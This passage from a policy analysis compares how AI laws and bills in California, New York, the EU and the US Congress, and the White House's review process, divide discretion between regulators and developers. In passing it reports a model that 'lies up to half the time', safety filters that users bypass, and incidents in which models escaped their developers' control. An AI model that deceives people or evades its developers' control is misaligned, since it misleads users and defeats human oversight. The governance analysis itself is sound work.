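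The designs compare as follows on the problems that Mowshowitz raised:

| Design | Gaming | Restrictiveness | Obsolescence | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice within bounds | A minimum limits what gamers can gain | Low if the bounds are wide | Lawmakers must update the bounds | A biased official can do only limited damage |
| Purpose test | Good against contrived schemes, poor against obvious gaps | Low, since the main rule can be looser | Good against new schemes | A timid authority may rarely use it |
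| Principles first, rules later | Poor unless officials can reject a company's reading | Low at first, but uncertain | Good until the rules harden | Large companies' habits may become the rules |
| Escalating enforcement | Good in repeated dealings, poor against a single gamble | Low for cooperative companies | Good, since officials can adapt | High risk without a well-informed third party |
| Safety case | Depends on how hard the reviewer looks | High when nobody can prove safety | Good if operators keep revising | Reviewers may accept paperwork |
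| Tightening only | Good, since officials can close gaps quickly | Rises over time | Good for new dangers, poor for outdated limits | Prevents favours but not punishment |
| Panels and appeals | Repeated appeals reward persistence | Fewer wrongful refusals, more delay | Little effect | Random panels are hard to influence |
| Competing private regulators | Depends on measurable outcomes | Low, since methods can vary | Good | High risk if developers choose their own regulator |

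## How much discretion AI laws and bills give regulators

No American law yet requires a company to get a permit before it trains or releases an AI model. American states have mostly let companies write their own safety rules, while the European Union has given officials the power to reject companies' rules. The White House can now hold models back in practice, although Congress has never passed a law giving it that power.

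### Company-written rules in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature fixed its scope by rule, covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties fall on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how the company approaches a list of subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities.

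The law requires a description but does not specify what the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be. Because compliance depends on whether a company keeps to its own threshold, breaching a cautious threshold once would violate the law, while keeping to a reckless one would not. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

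The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, and a judge then decides what a disputed clause means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court would not have had to accept OpenAI's reading of its own table. But the attorney general chooses whether to sue, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The act provides for fines but not for stopping a model, which may be one reason California's case against OpenAI relies on other laws.

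SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a statement made "in good faith" if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is the only provision in the law that takes good faith into account.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws, the deaths, injuries or damage must arise from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition could therefore cover a model that helped one poisoner kill 60 people, but it would not cover a model that helped 60 poisoners kill one person each.

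New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A judge could have found a release unlawful even if the company had followed its framework exactly. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, so New York's officials will have somewhat more room for judgment than California's. Companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

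Illinois has since passed a law of the same general kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such a law is probably easier to agree on because it leaves the hardest decisions to the companies.

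### What counts as appropriate in Europe

The European Union's AI Act also begins with the company's own assessment, but officials can overrule it. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on listed criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. It can change the threshold itself without new legislation.

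Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company defines its own tiers of risk, decides which risks are acceptable, and proceeds only if its model meets those criteria. But the tiers and safeguards must be "appropriate", which the code defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Officials who apply that definition are enforcing the purpose of the rules, as Mowshowitz wanted.

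Suppose a company's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but a determined user can get around it in an afternoon. The filter would satisfy a rule that required a 99% success rate. An official applying the code could still call it inappropriate, because determined users are the main danger. She could also ask xAI, which signed the safety chapter, why a model that lies up to half the time is acceptable, while California's attorney general can only ask whether xAI kept to the figure it published. But no filter is perfect, so an official who disliked a company could call almost any filter inappropriate.

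Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", it can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or order its recall. It can first negotiate with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. This step resembles the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

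Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The White House's voluntary review

For its first year or more, the second Trump administration mostly tried to prevent AI regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws. The administration's position changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

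President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe the process it set up:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
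3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer selects together with the government.

The order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It was weaker than a draft the White House had dropped a few weeks earlier. CyberScoop reported that the final text appeared to loosen provisions the industry had opposed.

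On paper, officials had broad discretion over which companies took part in the process, and every company was free to refuse. But Levi and colleagues warned that companies that refused might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied mandatory export controls to Anthropic's models. Under export law, a company that gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States may count as exporting it. A developer with foreign engineers or customers can therefore need a licence for much of its ordinary business. The Center for American Progress argued that "no single step creates a licensing regime" but that the administration's actions together amounted to one. Only some of those actions had legal force, but a developer deciding whether to decline a 30-day review would know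 that the Commerce Department had applied export controls to a competitor.

By late July the White House was reportedly close to a final framework for reviewing frontier AI models. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework in August but was still keeping it secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

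That month six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the administration that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, citing a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

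Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the quality of the audit will be harder to judge. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also write the internal standards and hire the auditors themselves. When factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors, the auditors reported many false readings.

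By December, journalists were describing government approval as normal practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States moved from an order that expressly disclaimed licensing to something close to licensing in six months, without a vote in Congress. Officials acted much faster than a legislature would have, as Mowshowitz would have expected given their discretion. But companies had no statute telling them what to prove or how to appeal.

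### Three bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the year's first serious federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the 269-page draft called for published safety frameworks, independent audits twice a year, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override made the draft, as written, worse than nothing.

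Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. This took seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called fast for Congress on any subject. But Congress had not passed the bill by early December, when Trahan's revised version was competing with two other proposals. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, because Maloy is a Republican.

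All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues show how the three differ, and the table compares them with existing rules.

| Instrument | What a developer must satisfy | Who examines the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its own published framework | The company | None in the act |
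| EU AI Act and code | "Appropriate" safeguards | The company and outside evaluators, then the Commission if it chooses | The Commission can restrict or recall it |
| June executive order | Nothing mandatory | The government, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block it |
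| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce can block release and issue emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive for companies, but it may not give officials less discretion. A law that lets officials block a model but sets no binding standards leaves them to decide each case largely on their own judgment. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), at least offered a test by defining acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk.

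Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause an accident costing $1 trillion. On the simplest reading of that test, the benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of an accident is below 2%. An official who puts the chance at 1% should therefore let the company proceed, while one who puts it at 3% should not. The result would depend on the official's guess, because a run of safe releases would hardly help to show which estimate is right.

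Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that, in the July version, an Under Secretary at the Commerce Department would license the independent verifiers. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for competing private regulators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers, welcomed the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He said that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and wanted verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. For catastrophic risks, however, the government would have few outcomes by which to judge the verifiers.

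The SAFE AI draft would have the government do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports part of the reasoning for this in its comments on a different blueprint. It argues that, with roughly five frontier companies to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to pass tests before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. If the agency had staff to test only two models at a time and five companies finished models in the same month, either three would have to wait or the testing would become superficial.

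The draft would also let officials demand the most of companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to keep development within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, so they would have a reason to be careful even where CAISI had set no standard.

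When Jacobs and her colleagues published an outline in November, she said the emergency power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promised due process and a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly. During those 18 months, officials could also halt a model before they had written the safety standards that were supposed to guide them.

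Anthropic had suggested a much narrower power in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

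The figures in this test fix only the size of the harm, so it is less of a rule than it looks. An official would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of a thousand deaths is an "imminent" risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and attributed the draft to Anthropic's business interests. A company that feared political punishment, which Anthropic had recently experienced in its dispute with the Pentagon, might also want a narrow test and would write much the same text.

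### Secret criteria and binding standards

The administration's critics object most strongly to criteria that nobody outside government can read. In August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "public process and standards" for restricting a model. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving companies' incentive to build trusted American models while still letting the government act quickly. The accompanying release, Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press complained of "appointees in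 Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret. If companies knew them, they could train a model to fail them, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But the White House could keep the tasks classified and still publish what kinds of ability the benchmark measures, who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can challenge it. The senators allowed for this by asking for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

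Favouritism is hard to detect without that much openness. Suppose two models get the same score, and officials clear one in a week but hold the other for a month. The second developer may suspect that officials are punishing it, but it can't see its rival's score. Secrecy keeps companies from gaming the test, but it also keeps them from showing that officials applied it unequally. Choosing trusted partners raises a similar problem, because a bank or power company that gets a model early can repair its software before its competitors do.

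Safety groups are more worried that companies will continue to set their own standards. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders after a summer of incidents in which models escaped their developers' control. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition urged Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. It accepted that voluntary agreements had made progress but said they would go only as far as the companies allowed. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.

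The two sets of critics have partly compatible demands. A published standard that binds every developer would satisfy the coalition and give a company that suspected favouritism something to compare its treatment with. But the coalition wants government to set the standards, which would put officials of an administration whose judgment the senators distrust in charge of them. The SAFE AI draft would do much of what the coalition asked for, but of the three bills it would also be the most useful to a hostile Commerce Secretary.

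### What American courts can review

A company that loses before a federal regulator can usually go to court, where a judge may set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal power. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, following the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now "exercise their independent judgment" about what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

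Agencies now have a harder time closing gaps in their laws by reinterpreting them. Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a developer moves much of the work into a later stage that it calls refinement. Before 2024, an agency could have announced that refinement counted as training and expected a court to accept that interpretation if it was reasonable. Now a judge may prefer the developer's reading. The agency would then have to ask Congress to amend the law, so a workaround it could once have closed in months might last for years.

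*Loper Bright* leaves Congress free to grant agencies discretion openly, and the Court noted that a statute can do this with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides how far the delegated power extends and whether the agency used it in a reasoned way, but leaves the choice itself to the agency. The SAFE AI draft's express power to set bounds on the growth of capabilities would therefore be much safer in court than the same power inferred from a general duty to promote safety. Neil Chilson's objection to the many uses of "reasonable" in SB 1047 would have more force against a federal bill under this ruling, because such words are now among the main ways to give an agency room for judgment.

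The ruling also concerns the meaning of laws, not technical facts. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, the Supreme Court said that judges should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A judge would probably also defer to a well-documented finding that a model could design a pathogen. The developer would have a better chance of overturning the finding if the agency had ignored contrary evidence or treated a similar model differently without explaining why.

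Courts offer much less protection against the powers the White House has used so far. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control law from most of the usual procedural requirements and judicial review, so a developer refused a licence would generally have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their authority. A company that agrees to a voluntary delay may have nothing to challenge, because no official has given it a formal order. A licensing law with a written test and a right of appeal could therefore leave officials with less unchecked discretion than they have now, even though it would give them more formal power.

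Congress once tried to shield regulators from political pressure by putting them in independent agencies, whose heads the President could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court has weakened that protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that the President could dismiss the single head of the consumer finance regulator at will. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let the President keep two dismissed members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their removal. According to the internet industry association eco, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court heard in December 2025, concerned the President's power to dismiss members of commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

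All three AI bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President can dismiss at any time, so none of them depends on that protection. If a President wanted a critic's model blocked or a friend's model approved, a Secretary who refused would risk dismissal. The President cannot dismiss state attorneys general, who could still enforce their states' laws if the federal regulator excused a favoured company. California's attorney general, though, could hold that company only to the framework it had written itself.
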